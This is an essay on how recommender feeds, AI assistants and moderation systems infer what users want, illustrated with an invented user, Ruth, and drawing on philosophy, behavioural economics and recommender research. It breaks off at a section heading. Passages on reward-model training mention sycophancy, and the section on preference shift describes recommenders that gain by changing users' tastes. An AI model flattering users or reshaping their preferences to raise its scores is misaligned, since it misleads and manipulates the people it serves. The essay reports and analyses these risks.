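# Inferring what users want for themselves in AI recommendation, assistance and moderation

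## Impulses, considered wants and other people's standards

Recommender systems, AI assistants and moderation systems all act on guesses about what a person wants. A recommender system chooses and orders the items a user sees, such as the posts in a social media feed. An AI assistant answers requests in conversation and often has to fill in what a request leaves out. A moderation system removes or hides material that breaks a platform's rules or that a user has asked not to see. These systems can only infer what people want from evidence such as users' clicks, survey answers or the judgements of paid raters, and this evidence can conflict.

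Suppose a user called Ruth watches celebrity clips most nights, for longer than she means to. When the platform sends her a survey, she ticks the box for more political news. When a friend asks what she would like the app to be good for, she thinks about it and says pottery tutorials, because she bought a wheel two years ago and has hardly used it. The platform would put clips at the top of her feed if it went by her behaviour, news if it went by her survey answer, and pottery tutorials if it went by her considered answer.

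### How a feed is made

Large feeds work in broadly similar ways. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, reconstructed the process from company blog posts, employees' papers, journalism and leaked documents. First, automated moderation filters remove items in forbidden categories or mark them for a lower place. Candidate generation then cuts the remaining pool, possibly millions of items, to about 500 that might interest the user. Next, a ranking model scores each candidate, and the system sorts them by score. Finally, re-ranking adjusts the list as a whole so that one author or news story does not fill the screen. On X, for instance, a second post by the same author keeps only 62.5 per cent of its score, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned walkthrough of the code that X published in August 2026.

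For Ruth the score matters most. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) describes the whole process as recommending the items most advantageous to a platform's goals. Thorburn and colleagues put it more generously, as some combination of value to the user, the content's maker, the platform and society. In practice the score is mostly a weighted sum of predictions about engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical paper on feeds and authenticity, reproduces a simplified formula from Thorburn and colleagues. Without its terms for shares and fake accounts, and with watch time standing for time spent on an item, it runs:

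score = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 4 × (expected watch time) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

P(like) is the predicted probability that this user will like this item, and P(comment) works the same way. The last two terms are penalties, based on estimates that the item belongs to a category the platform wants less of. Suppose that at midnight the models make these predictions for Ruth (the numbers are invented, with watch time in minutes):

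| Item | P(like) | P(comment) | Watch time | P(low-quality news) | P(clickbait) | Score | Score if watch time counts 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity clip | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.15 | 1.86 | 0.26 |
| Pottery tutorial | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.36 | 0.76 |
| Political report | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

With a weight of 4 on watch time, the celebrity clip ranks first. If the company halves that weight, the pottery tutorial overtakes it, even though neither Ruth nor the predictions have changed. The change happens to suit Ruth, but the company didn't base it on anything it knew about her. The same change would be a mistake for a user who has thought about the matter and still wants celebrity clips at midnight.

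Someone other than the user usually decides each weight. Staff may set it by hand, or they may choose an overriding measure such as retention and let an algorithm tune the weight to raise it. An exception is MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky, which *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) presents as one that users can inspect and change.

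X made its ranking decisions unusually visible in August 2026 by releasing the weights it gives different signals, as Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* relayed. In the list that Social Media Today printed, a like counts 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and copying a post's link about 20, while "not interested" counts −43 and a report −234. JOPR explains that each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will act, not a count of past actions, and that because reports are rare, their tiny probability needs a large weight to affect the score at all. Some users were therefore wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes.

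Platforms also adjust their weights frequently, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* observed after an earlier release of Twitter's algorithm. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the code, put X's weight for a like at 0.708 and for "not interested" at −55.72 by early December 2026.

Occasionally the reason for a change is public. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) described X's feed as mistaking outrage for interest. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, replied that staff already knew angry replies were bringing people more posts that angered them, and had raised the reply weight for friends' posts in response. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes Bier calling this a "15x boost", but JOPR reads the code as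 adding 15, which raises the weight from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other.

### Learning from labels and ratings

Moderation classifiers also learn from people, but seldom from the users whose feeds they filter. A company writes a policy, on harassment for example, and pays raters to label thousands of posts as breaches or not. Engineers then train a model to match those labels as closely as possible, so its output for a new post is in effect an estimate of how likely the raters would have been to call it a breach. Staff choose a threshold above which the platform hides or removes the post. A low threshold catches more abuse but also more harmless jokes. When raters disagree, a common practice is to keep only the majority's label, so the model is not trained on the minority's view of harassment. A user may find a crude joke about a film star harmless or unbearable,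 but that reaction doesn't affect the classifier's estimate of whether a rater applying the company's policy would flag it.

Assistants owe much of their manner to ratings as well. A language model first learns to predict text, which does not by itself make it useful to talk to. In a common next step, the company shows raters two answers to the same request and asks which is better. Engineers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a number, r. The usual assumption is that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their numbers:

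P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If two answers have equal scores, a rater has a one-half chance of preferring either, and a lead of two points raises the chance for the higher-scoring answer to about 88 per cent. The company then trains the assistant to produce answers with high scores. Some companies now get some of the ratings from AI models that apply written rules, but the user is still not the judge. If Ruth asks an assistant how to spend a free evening, the answer reflects what raters or rule-writers thought was a good answer to such a question. Raters may also favour an answer because it agrees with them, which can lead to sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user without good grounds.

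### Revealed, stated and reflective preferences

A revealed preference is one inferred from what a person does. A stated preference is one a person reports when asked. A reflective preference, which some studies call an ideal preference, is what a person wants after thinking it over by their own standards. Ruth's revealed preference is for celebrity clips, her stated preference is for political news, and her reflective preference is for pottery.

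Behaviour is ambiguous evidence of what a user wants. Brown imagines a user who scrolls past one video and stops on the next for twelve seconds. Several explanations fit the same log entry. The user may enjoy such videos and want more. The video may merely have caught the eye of someone who has no preference between the two, or who thinks it a waste of time and would rather have seen the skipped video or something different from both. The user may also have hate-watched it, or stopped scrolling to listen to a spouse.

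If Lerman (2026) is right in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, the errors are unlikely to cancel out. Quick emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements because they are more frequent and more alike from one person to the next, so a system trained for predictive accuracy models them best. Lerman draws this from psychological theories of fast and slow thinking and does not measure it directly. It would explain how a platform could predict Ruth's behaviour at midnight far better than her behaviour on a Sunday afternoon.

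Asking people what they want can also produce misleading answers. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared the reasons people gave for wanting AI help with emails to the emails they preferred to have help with. Participants often mentioned quality and personalisation, but neither predicted their choices. One explanation the paper offers is social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that others would approve of, since needing help with urgent emails sounds more professional than wanting to avoid mental effort. The paper also suggests that people build their reasons from whichever memories come most easily, so the mismatch alone does not establish that professional norms shaped the answers. Ruth, similarly, may have ticked political news because she wants it or because she thinks a responsible adult would.

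### Desires about desires, and whose standards they meet

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* separates first-order desires, which are desires to do or have something, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's desires. This distinction helps describe the difference between what Ruth wants at midnight and what she wants on Sundays. She wants another clip, but she also wants not to want it. Frankfurt's best-known case is an unwilling addict, who craves a drug, wants to be free of the craving and takes the drug anyway, a "passive bystander to the forces that move him". A willing addict has the same craving and is glad of it, so a record of only their drug-taking would show no difference between the two.

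Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for a creature that follows whichever desire is strongest and does not care which one wins. Engineers who train a feed on clicks alone treat every user as a wanton. Brown similarly argues, in terms of authenticity, that current recommenders draw people away from the wants they endorse because the signals these systems rely on cannot reveal second-order desires.

Sorting desires into Frankfurt's first and second orders, however, does not reveal where they came from. Brown describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather paint. She practises law every day without endorsing her desire to do so. Suppose instead that she has absorbed her parents' view so thoroughly that she wants to want to practise law, and her urge to paint embarrasses her. Her desires now agree at both levels because she has adopted her parents' standard. Philosophers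 dispute whether a want with that history can still be her own.

The psychologist E. Tory Higgins made the missing question part of a theory. *Self-Discrepancy*, published in 1987, compares a person's actual self with two kinds of guide. The ideal self is made up of attributes that someone hopes the person will have, and the ought self of attributes that someone thinks it is the person's duty to have. The "someone" is the important part. Higgins allowed each guide to come from the person's own standpoint or from that of another person who matters to them, such as a parent or a close friend. For Ruth the guides might look like this:

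| | Ruth's own standpoint | Another person's standpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal self | She would love to make her own bowls | Her mother hopes she will go back to the piano |
| Ought self | She believes that voters have a duty to follow the news | Her closest colleague thinks she ought to know about the budget vote |

Higgins used the scheme to predict that falling short of an ideal would bring dejection, such as disappointment, and falling short of an ought would bring agitation, such as fear or guilt. For working out what Ruth wants, whose standard it is matters more than whether it is an ideal or an ought. Her vote for political news may express a duty that she accepts and would still accept after reflection. In that case she wants the news by her own standards, even if she never enjoys it. Or she may have ticked the box because her colleague would have. The survey records the same tick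 either way, and Ruth may be unsure which reason was hers. In Higgins's theory, the colleague's standpoint is what Ruth believes her colleague thinks, so it is already in her mind when she answers.

### Two errors

A system that infers what Ruth wants can mistake an impulse for a want. For example, she watches clips at midnight, so the feed shows her more. The system can also mistake an external standard for a want. An external standard is someone else's view of what she should want, whether it comes from her family, the public, a company, a regulator or an AI model. A feed makes this error if it fills up with political news because she gave her colleague's answer. An assistant makes the same error if it steers her towards the piano because its raters thought music was a good use of an evening, and presents this as what she wanted.

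Mistaking an external standard for what a person wants is different from paternalism, which means overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good. The feed treated Ruth's survey answer as what she wanted, but it was not designed to improve her. A designer who knows that she does not want political news may still push it on her for her own good, which is paternalistic but involves no mistake about her wants.

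Guarding against either error, following users' impulses or imposing other people's standards, tends to make the other more likely. The natural remedy for trusting clicks too much is to give weight to what people say, to raters' judgments or to a designer's notion of quality, but any of these can introduce external standards. Returning to clicks to avoid those standards means following impulses again.

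The problem of external standards arose in computing long before social media feeds. In the 1960s Warren Teitelman argued for systems that would "do what I mean", interpreting what a user intended to type and correcting the errors. Critics replied that the result was "do what Teitelman means". Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018), in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, describe this as an early case of designers substituting their own intentions for the user's.

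In *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) objected that recommender research had drifted from ratings, which users typed in, to clicks and purchases, which are plentiful and predict later behaviour well. When stated preferences and behaviour disagreed, developers tended to ignore the stated preferences. The paper cites a 2014 talk in which Neil Hunt of Netflix gave the example that the company's key measure, people watching films, could not distinguish a viewer who got value from the service from one who was addicted to it.

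Ekstrand and Willemsen see two possibilities when a user says one thing and does another. The user may not understand their own desires, and then following the behaviour works well. Or the user may be unhappy with the behaviour and wish to change it, and then following it entrenches the habit. Ruth's political news fits neither description if she gave the answer she thought proper, understood her own desires and had no plan to change. Ekstrand and Willemsen do ask whose values a system embeds, but they also want recommenders to predict what users "should choose or do in the future" to become healthier, fitter, more sustainable or culturally aware, and people often hold those goals on behalf of others.

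Lyngs and colleagues discuss what to measure instead through a comic dialogue among executives at Gamaface, a fictional company whose software nudges three billion people around the clock. Randy, a libertarian, would keep measuring engagement but correct for addiction by occasionally asking users to rate, from 1 to 10, how far they are doing what they most want to do. Harald, a user researcher, would minimise regret by having users review a timeline of what they did and rate how closely it matched what they would like their "ideal self" to do. Nichola, the ethicist, thinks Harald is asking too much of individuals. She would draw on the experience of older users who resemble them, or on psychologists' findings combined with a philosophy or religion that the user picks. Randy finds all such nudging paternalistic and thinks it disrespectful to override a present desire for the sake of an inferred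 ideal. Nichola also has doubts about using regret, because a person might have regretted the alternative even more.

Each proposal has a problem in Ruth's case. She gets Randy's question at midnight, when she may sincerely say that she is doing just what she wants. Harald's timeline includes a question about her ideal self but omits Higgins's question of whose ideal it is. Nichola's proposal openly brings in other people's standards, although Ruth would have at least some say in which ones.

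Lyngs and colleagues conclude that every metric carries assumptions about human nature and the good life, and that there are few decisive arguments for any one being the best. They do think that equating what people truly want with clicks or time spent is clearly worse than the alternatives. They suggest letting users choose among methods of inferring their preferences. Ruth could then decide for herself, though her choice could still depend on her mood that evening and perhaps on thoughts of her colleague.

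## When a want counts as the user's own

Even if Ruth could choose how a platform infers her wants, its designers would need some idea of what counts as a correct inference. Philosophers and economists have proposed several tests for whether a want is a person's own. Under the reflective endorsement test, a want is Ruth's own if she approves of it when she thinks it over. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made people's own judgment central by setting policy makers the goal of making people better off "as judged by themselves". A more demanding test is based on what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. A historical test is based on how she came to have the want, and rules it out if somebody manipulated her into it.

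| Test | Celebrity clips | Political news | Pottery tutorials |
|---|---|---|---|
| She endorses the want on reflection | No, she would rather not want them | Only if she accepts a duty to follow the news | Yes |
| She judges herself better off | Yes at midnight, no on Sunday | She says so in the survey, perhaps with her colleague in mind | Yes on Sunday, perhaps not at midnight |
| She would want it if fully informed | Possibly, if she underrates how well clips help her unwind | Possibly not, if the news upsets her and changes nothing she does | Not if the wheel stands idle because she dislikes throwing pots |
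| Nobody manipulated her into it | Doubtful, if the feed built up the taste | Yes, if her colleague only argued for it | Doubtful, if an advert for wheels caught her at a low moment |

Most of these verdicts depend on facts that a platform does not have, and some depend on facts that Ruth does not have either.

### Endorsement and other people's advice

Brown's account of authenticity builds on endorsement and adds self-understanding. People are authentic in one respect when they act on desires they endorse, which Brown calls volitional alignment. They are authentic in another when they understand themselves well enough to know what those desires are, or to form ones that suit them. Someone can do well in one respect and badly in the other. Ruth might wholeheartedly spend every evening on pottery tutorials and still be wrong about herself, because what she likes is the idea of being a potter.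 Brown also treats alignment as something people aspire to. The desires Ruth endorses help make her who she is even when she fails to act on them, so watching clips at midnight for two years doesn't make clips what she really wants.

Nobody is born with second-order desires, and Brown argues that introspection is only one way of arriving at them. The lawyer who would rather paint might feel no frustration until a colleague asks whether she had always seen herself practising law. A mother might ask her son, who is set on becoming an oncologist, how he would feel about giving patients bad news several times a month. The colleague and the mother influence what someone else wants, but the resulting want can still be that person's own, because they offer a question or a reason that the person can weigh. If Ruth's colleague explains how the budget vote will affect Ruth's rent, and Ruth finds that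 she cares, her wish for political news is her own even though she would never have formed it alone. The wish is not her own if she ticked the box only to feel like someone her colleague would respect, and would untick it on noticing this.

Reasons matter because the listener can reject them. Brown imagines telling a partner to take a new job. After fourteen years together, "you should" carries some weight, but "you'll cut your commute time in half" is more useful because a partner who doesn't mind commuting can reject that reason.

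Brown thinks that feeds can help in a similar way. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, came to realise that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian or bisexual themes. Brown contrasts her with an invented user, Farah, who sees herself as a progressive Muslim but notices that her feed is full of posts for conservative women. Farah concludes that she must behave like a conservative and cuts back contact with her relatives, but the posts were chosen only because of her neighbourhood. The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to learning about oneself this way, because people who let a statistical generalisation settle what they feel have stopped making up their own minds. Brown replies that the objection applies only to someone who defers without thinking, whereas the recommendations prompted House to ask a question that she answered herself. That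 seems right, but Farah also reflected. She went wrong because she had no way to check why she was seeing the posts, which is why Brown wants recommendations to come with explanations.

The endorsement test is weakest when someone has completely absorbed another person's standard, like the lawyer who came to share her parents' ambition. Brown's requirement of self-understanding gives some reason to doubt that the ambition is her own, since she may have misread what suits her, but it would not rule out the wants of everyone who learned their values at home. Brown also finds plausible the philosopher Charles Taylor's view that an authentic person's second-order desires must relate to publicly shared values, because otherwise a life devoted to counting blades of grass would qualify. If Taylor is right, an authentic want depends partly on outside standards, so a designer could not find Ruth's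 own wants by excluding everything she got from other people.

### "As judged by themselves"

A nudge steers people by changing how options appear, while leaving every option open. Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, argued that Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* justifies nudges by using "as judged by themselves" in two senses. The first covers failures of self-control that people admit to. For example, Thaler once took a bowl of cashew nuts away from dinner guests who were spoiling their appetites, and they thanked him at once. The second is hypothetical, and refers to what people would have decided with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. It covers far more cases, including that of a man who eats fatty food for years in the sincere belief that his diet is sensible, even though only an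 expert, and never the man himself, has judged the diet to be a mistake. Sugden objects that *Nudge* relies on the second sense to justify a wide range of nudges, but on the first to appear to respect the individual.

Sugden shows how much the two differ by imagining a questionnaire for Jane, an overweight cafeteria customer who knows what dieticians advise and usually takes the cream cake anyway. She could tick a statement that she always resolves not to take the cake but can't resist it. She could also say that living to a great age doesn't appeal to her, that her fat grandparents lived long lives, or that the experts will have changed their minds in a few years. An outsider may detect a bias behind each of these last three answers, but Jane doesn't admit to an error in any of them. Sugden guesses that most people would rather not explain their behaviour as a mistake. Ruth, asked about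 the clips, might say that she can't stop, which would be a request for help, but she might instead say that she has been on her feet all day, which wouldn't be.

Sunstein's reply, *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), sorts the cases differently. Many people have a clear goal and need help reaching it, like a heart patient who wants to take his pills, forgets, and is glad of a text message. Many others know that they lack self-control, like a smoker who is grateful that gruesome pictures on the packet got him to quit. When Sunstein surveyed about 200 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, 70 per cent said they had a self-control issue. He grants that the criterion works less well when the nudge creates the preference. For example, Mary likes the cheap health plan her employer enrolled her in and has no interest in switching, but she would also have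 liked an expensive plan if she had been enrolled in that instead. He argues that the criterion still rules out plans she would dislike, but that to choose among the rest, a designer has to look into her welfare directly or find out what informed people pick when they must choose actively.

Sugden replied in 2018 that the survey set a very low bar, because it covered any issue, however small, in any part of life, and that its opening words, "Many people believe", were a nudge. He proposed looking at how many people use tools to restrain themselves. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, users locked about 3,000 accounts a week with a "panic button", roughly one for every 900 users.

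The evidence on phone use supports Sunstein better than the evidence on betting does. In an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, which Brown cites, participants could set limits on their own screen time that they could not easily override. Nobody paid them to set limits, yet 78 per cent set binding ones and kept them into the final weeks, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. People who join such a study may worry about their phones more than most. Even so, by the measure Sugden recommends, admitted problems of self-control look common among phone users. However, a limit shows only that someone wants less screen time. Ruth's platform could use one to decide to stop at half past eleven, but not to choose between showing pottery and the budget vote before then.

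The more fundamental part of Sugden's reply concerns Thomas, a patient in one of Sunstein's examples who must decide whether to have an operation. Thomas agrees after his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing, but would have refused if the doctor had stressed what he could lose by accepting. Sunstein supposed that Thomas would be content either way. Sugden points out that Thomas might read a website stressing the risks shortly before surgery and wish he had said no. If Thomas's judgement depends on the context, it cannot determine which context he should judge in. Ruth's judgement also depends on context. She is happy with her feed at midnight, regrets it on Sunday and feels ignorant at work on Monday. So a platform that chooses when to send the survey has some control over what she turns out to want.

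### Preference purification

A designer might treat the disagreement between Ruth at midnight and Ruth on Sunday as a sign that one of them has made a mistake. The designer would identify choices that violate some principle of rational choice, attribute them to inattention, temptation or bias, and work out what Ruth would have chosen without those influences. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends this method for measuring welfare but has serious reservations about nudging, called it preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that it presupposes a consistent chooser inside each of us whose decisions are distorted by our psychology. Behavioural economists have a great deal of evidence about the distortions, but they assume without evidence that the consistent chooser exists.

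Two experiments that Infante and colleagues discuss show why this matters. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler had some students choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, and gave other students the mug before asking at what prices they would sell it back. Both groups would go home with either a mug or cash, but the median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. People plausibly feel a loss more keenly than a gain, which would explain the difference, but it does not follow that either figure is a true value distorted by error. In the other experiment, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a snack for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than those who chose after lunch. The time of choosing seems a poor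 reason to want a different snack next week, but it would be hard to say whether choosing the apple or choosing the Mars bar was the mistake.

Infante and colleagues accept purification where there is an independent way to rank the options. If two energy suppliers sell the same product and a customer accidentally picks the more expensive tariff, it is reasonable to call that an error. The equivalent for Ruth would be paying twice for the same film, but there is no independent ranking that places a pottery tutorial above a celebrity clip.

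Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends the informed-want test against the inner-agent objection and several others. One defence drops the inner agent and defines purified preferences as those that would make a person's attitudes fit together. Someone who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges damage it and regrets every binge would be more coherent without them, and we can say so without assuming an inner agent. This is an improvement, and a designer could apply it to Ruth, whose regrets and unused wheel both count against the clips. But it gives a definite answer only when the rest of a person's attitudes point one way. Ruth could become consistent by giving up clips or by ceasing to feel guilty about them, and coherence alone does not favour either.

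A designer who fills that gap with their own opinion about clips is applying an external standard and attributing it to Ruth's informed self. Sugden finds that Thaler and Sunstein do the same in *Nudge* when they infer from the harms of obesity that obese people must be choosing badly, without identifying any particular error in those people's reasoning. The informed-want test is safest when the missing information is specific and the designer can give it to Ruth. For example, the designer can tell her that she watched clips for eleven hours last week and see what she does, without guessing what an ideal version of her would want.

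### Answers made by asking, and wants made by scarcity

All of this assumes that Ruth has a want for the platform to find. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often build a preference when somebody asks for it. In his research with Sarah Lichtenstein, people considered two bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and one with a poor chance of a large prize. Many chose the first but put a higher price on the second. People pay more attention to the odds when choosing and to the money when pricing, so the method of asking helps to produce the answer. Ruth might similarly name political news if a survey offers her a list of topics, and pottery if a friend asks what she would miss.

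A constructed want can still be Ruth's own. Brown accepts Slovic's point but argues that people still need to know themselves to construct desires they will be happy living by. Construction does, however, undermine the idea that a survey simply measures wants that already exist. If the platform's question partly created Ruth's answer, the platform can't cite that answer as proof that it was only giving her what she already wanted.

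The political theorist Jon Elster described a different difficulty in *Sour Grapes* (1983), whose title comes from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. People stop wanting what they cannot have, usually without noticing, and Elster called the resulting wants adaptive preferences. Suppose that Ruth's feed offers only poor pottery tutorials for a year, and she gradually decides that pottery was never for her. She now endorses her feed, judges herself well off, and gives survey answers that agree with her clicks. Elster distinguished this from deliberately giving up an aim one cannot achieve, which a person can do for good reasons. Ruth's present state of mind might be identical in both cases, so a platform would need to know how she got there. It could also offer good tutorials again and watch whether her interest returns, although the new tutorials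 might have created that interest.

Wants can adapt without anyone manipulating them. As Brown summarises their account, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum treat manipulation as hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities to steer them towards the manipulator's ends. Their example is a leaked Facebook strategy document about working out when young people feel "stressed", "defeated" or "useless", which advertisers could use to time their advertisements. On this account, Ruth's colleague is not a manipulator, because he argues openly over lunch. An advertiser who sold Ruth her pottery wheel by detecting a bad week might be one, and her most cherished want would then have the worst history of the three. It would still be odd to conclude that she must give it up. If she still wants to make bowls after learning how the advert reached her, the want has survived the most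 relevant challenge to it.

### When the system changes the want

A feed can change what Ruth wants without anyone at the company intending it. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), by Micah Carroll and colleagues, starts from the observation that a recommender trained to maximise long-term results has an incentive to change its users' preferences, because users with predictable, easily satisfied tastes make those results easier to achieve. Training it only for immediate results removes the incentive to plan such changes but, according to the paper, can still cause systematic, undesirable shifts. If the feed shows Ruth clips every midnight because they hold her attention that night, her tastes may still drift towards clips.

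Invented numbers show why it is hard to say what the system should maximise instead. Let r(a, θ) be the value of an evening's content a to someone with wants θ. Ruth at present values an evening of pottery at 5 and an evening of clips at 1. After thirty consecutive evenings of clips her tastes would reverse, and clips would be worth 9 to her and pottery 1. A system planning 100 evenings could add up the values in several ways:

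| Whose wants supply the values | 100 evenings of pottery | 100 evenings of clips |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's on each evening, Σ r(a_t, θ_t) | 500 | 660 |
| Ruth's at the start, Σ r(a_t, θ_0) | 500 | 100 |
| Ruth's at the end, Σ r(a_t, θ_100) | 500 | 900 |

If the system scores each evening by what Ruth wants that evening, it will give her thirty poor evenings to make her easier to please. She will be sincerely satisfied at the end, so a final survey would not expose the problem. Scoring by the wants she started with prevents this, but it also gives no credit for good changes. If the tutorials had led her to love Japanese ceramics, and she was glad they had, the system would still score her evenings by what she wanted before.

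In a 2022 version of their paper, Carroll and colleagues proposed estimating how a recommender would shift users' preferences before releasing it, and penalising shifts outside a range considered safe. One way to define that range is by how preferences would have changed without the recommender. In simulations, recommenders that stayed within the range avoided manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement. The method depends on a model of how real people's tastes develop, and on a choice of baseline that cannot be settled by data alone. It could also block changes that people would welcome. Ellie House might never have reached her conclusion about herself without the series on Netflix and Spotify, and penalties for moving her away from her expected path could have led a system to withhold them.

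*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) generalises the problem by modelling decisions in which an AI system's actions can change a person's standard of evaluation. It shows that training methods that assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing people in ways they may not want. It also compares eight definitions of what it would mean for the system to serve someone whose wants change, and finds that each one either permits some undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be of much use. Another definition might avoid both problems, but the result suggests that no simple formula will settle which version of Ruth the feed should serve.

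### From choice to preference to welfare

If wants are this unstable, it is fair to ask what recommender researchers mean by giving people what they want. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that the field has no coherent answer. Researchers commonly describe a recommender as estimating a user's preferences and using them to find items that are good for the user. This description also serves as a moral justification, because it implies that recommenders benefit people by satisfying their preferences. The justification holds only if choices are good evidence of preferences and satisfying those preferences makes people better off. Khosrowi and Beck find that most of the research has no explicit theory of which preferences matter for welfare and instead alludes to economic ideas that behavioural scientists and philosophers have since discredited.

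In Ruth's case, the links from choice to preference and from preference to welfare can both fail. Her midnight viewing, like the drug-taking of Frankfurt's unwilling addict, is poor evidence of what she prefers. The usual reply is to define preference as whatever choices reveal, which makes the link between them true by definition. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, considers three strategies for rescuing that idea and rejects them all. Even if one worked, it would weaken the link to welfare, because we would have no reason to think that satisfying a preference defined this way was good for the person who had it. The link to welfare can also fail when the platform correctly identifies what Ruth wants. For instance, she might want political news out of duty and be no happier for getting it.

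Khosrowi and Beck's criticism is a strong objection to how recommenders are justified, but it does not show that recommenders harm people or that a rough proxy is useless. Someone who searches for "how to centre clay" very probably wants to know. A company could avoid the objection by claiming only to predict clicks, but it would then have to stop describing its feed as a service to the user's interests. Khosrowi and Beck call for an interdisciplinary programme to supply the missing theory, and others see a similar gap. Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare*, propose borrowing from welfare economics, but their concern is social welfare, and a system that maximised social welfare could reasonably trade Ruth's wants against other people's.

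*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) offers a more concrete remedy for apps that suggest where to go and what to do. It defines a user's welfare as net utility and sets two welfare criteria for a system to check before it makes a suggestion. When a benefit is doubtful, the system should abstain and let the user choose unaided, or prefer a conservative option that is less likely to leave them worse off. This at least makes the step from preference to welfare explicit, so people can dispute it. But somebody still has to specify the utility, and abstaining is harder for a feed than for a travel app. Sunstein and Thaler describe a similar problem in a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever is most prominent. The director has to put something at the front, and cannot defer to the customers' preferences if those depend on the display. A feed could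 show posts by date, but that order also favours some posts over others.

### Caring about users without overruling them

Sunstein and Thaler concluded that some paternalism is unavoidable. The definition of paternalism matters to companies that want their feeds to do people good. *Click-Gap, paternalism, and tech giants' relationships with their users* (Donohue, 2023) uses a change that Facebook made in 2019 as its test case. The change, Click-Gap, compared the clicks a website received from within Facebook with those it received from elsewhere, and moved posts down the feed if their site depended unusually heavily on Facebook. Facebook said it aimed to slow the spread of misinformation. The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham called this paternalistic because Facebook acted regardless of what it believed users wished, and only because it judged that they would be better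 informed. They still thought the change was justified, because everyone affected could reasonably endorse it.

Donohue objects that this definition leads to absurd advice. To protect a company from the charge of paternalism, an ethics committee could tell it to stop caring about its users, or to make sure it also had a selfish motive. Donohue argues that paternalism is wrong because one person takes a decision that properly belongs to another. A mother may insist that her son wear a coat in freezing weather, but it would be strange for her to dictate the colour, even if she sincerely believed blue was good for him. Someone can care about another person's well-being and still leave that person's decisions to them, so companies can treat users' well-being as a reason for action without being paternalistic.

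It is harder to say whether a feed's order is more like the coat or its colour. Donohue tentatively places it in a shared sphere. The company owns the platform, but users depend on it, helped to build it and joined before the company changed the rules. Society also has a claim because the feed affects so many people. Users may be owed more choice, possibly including a way to opt out of updates. This view fits Ruth's situation better than a rule about motives. Demoting fabricated news in her feed is easier to defend than deciding that she ought to prefer pottery to celebrities, even if the company means well.

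Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold that manipulation thwarts people's capacity to make decisions they can "recognize and endorse as their own", and kind intentions do not remove that worry. Suppose the feed correctly guesses that Ruth would rather see tutorials than clips after eleven, and silently makes the switch every night. She spends her evenings as she would wish to, but she has made no decision, and if the guess had been wrong she would have had no chance to object.

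Sunstein would probably see this as a milder case, which he calls paternalism about means. A satellite navigation device, for example, is meant to find a better route than the driver would, but the driver still chooses the destination. Sugden thinks that calling such a device paternalistic makes the word useless, because every car mechanic and gardener would then be a paternalist. Either way, the comparison makes the feed look better than it is, because Ruth didn't tell the feed her goal. The feed inferred it from what she did on other nights.

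## What behaviour and answers can reveal in principle

A feed that infers Ruth's goal from her behaviour on other nights might get it wrong because it has data from too few of them, in which case more nights will help. But if her behaviour fits several quite different goals equally well, more nights won't show which one she has. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of the available kind could single out its value. If users' wants are not identifiable from clicks, a company can't solve the problem by recording more clicks, and has to collect another kind of data or make assumptions.

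Lerman calls inferring a state of mind from the behaviour it produced the "inversion problem". Formal models are useful here because their builders generate behaviour from known wants, so anyone can check whether the behaviour is enough to recover those wants.

### Long sessions, good and bad

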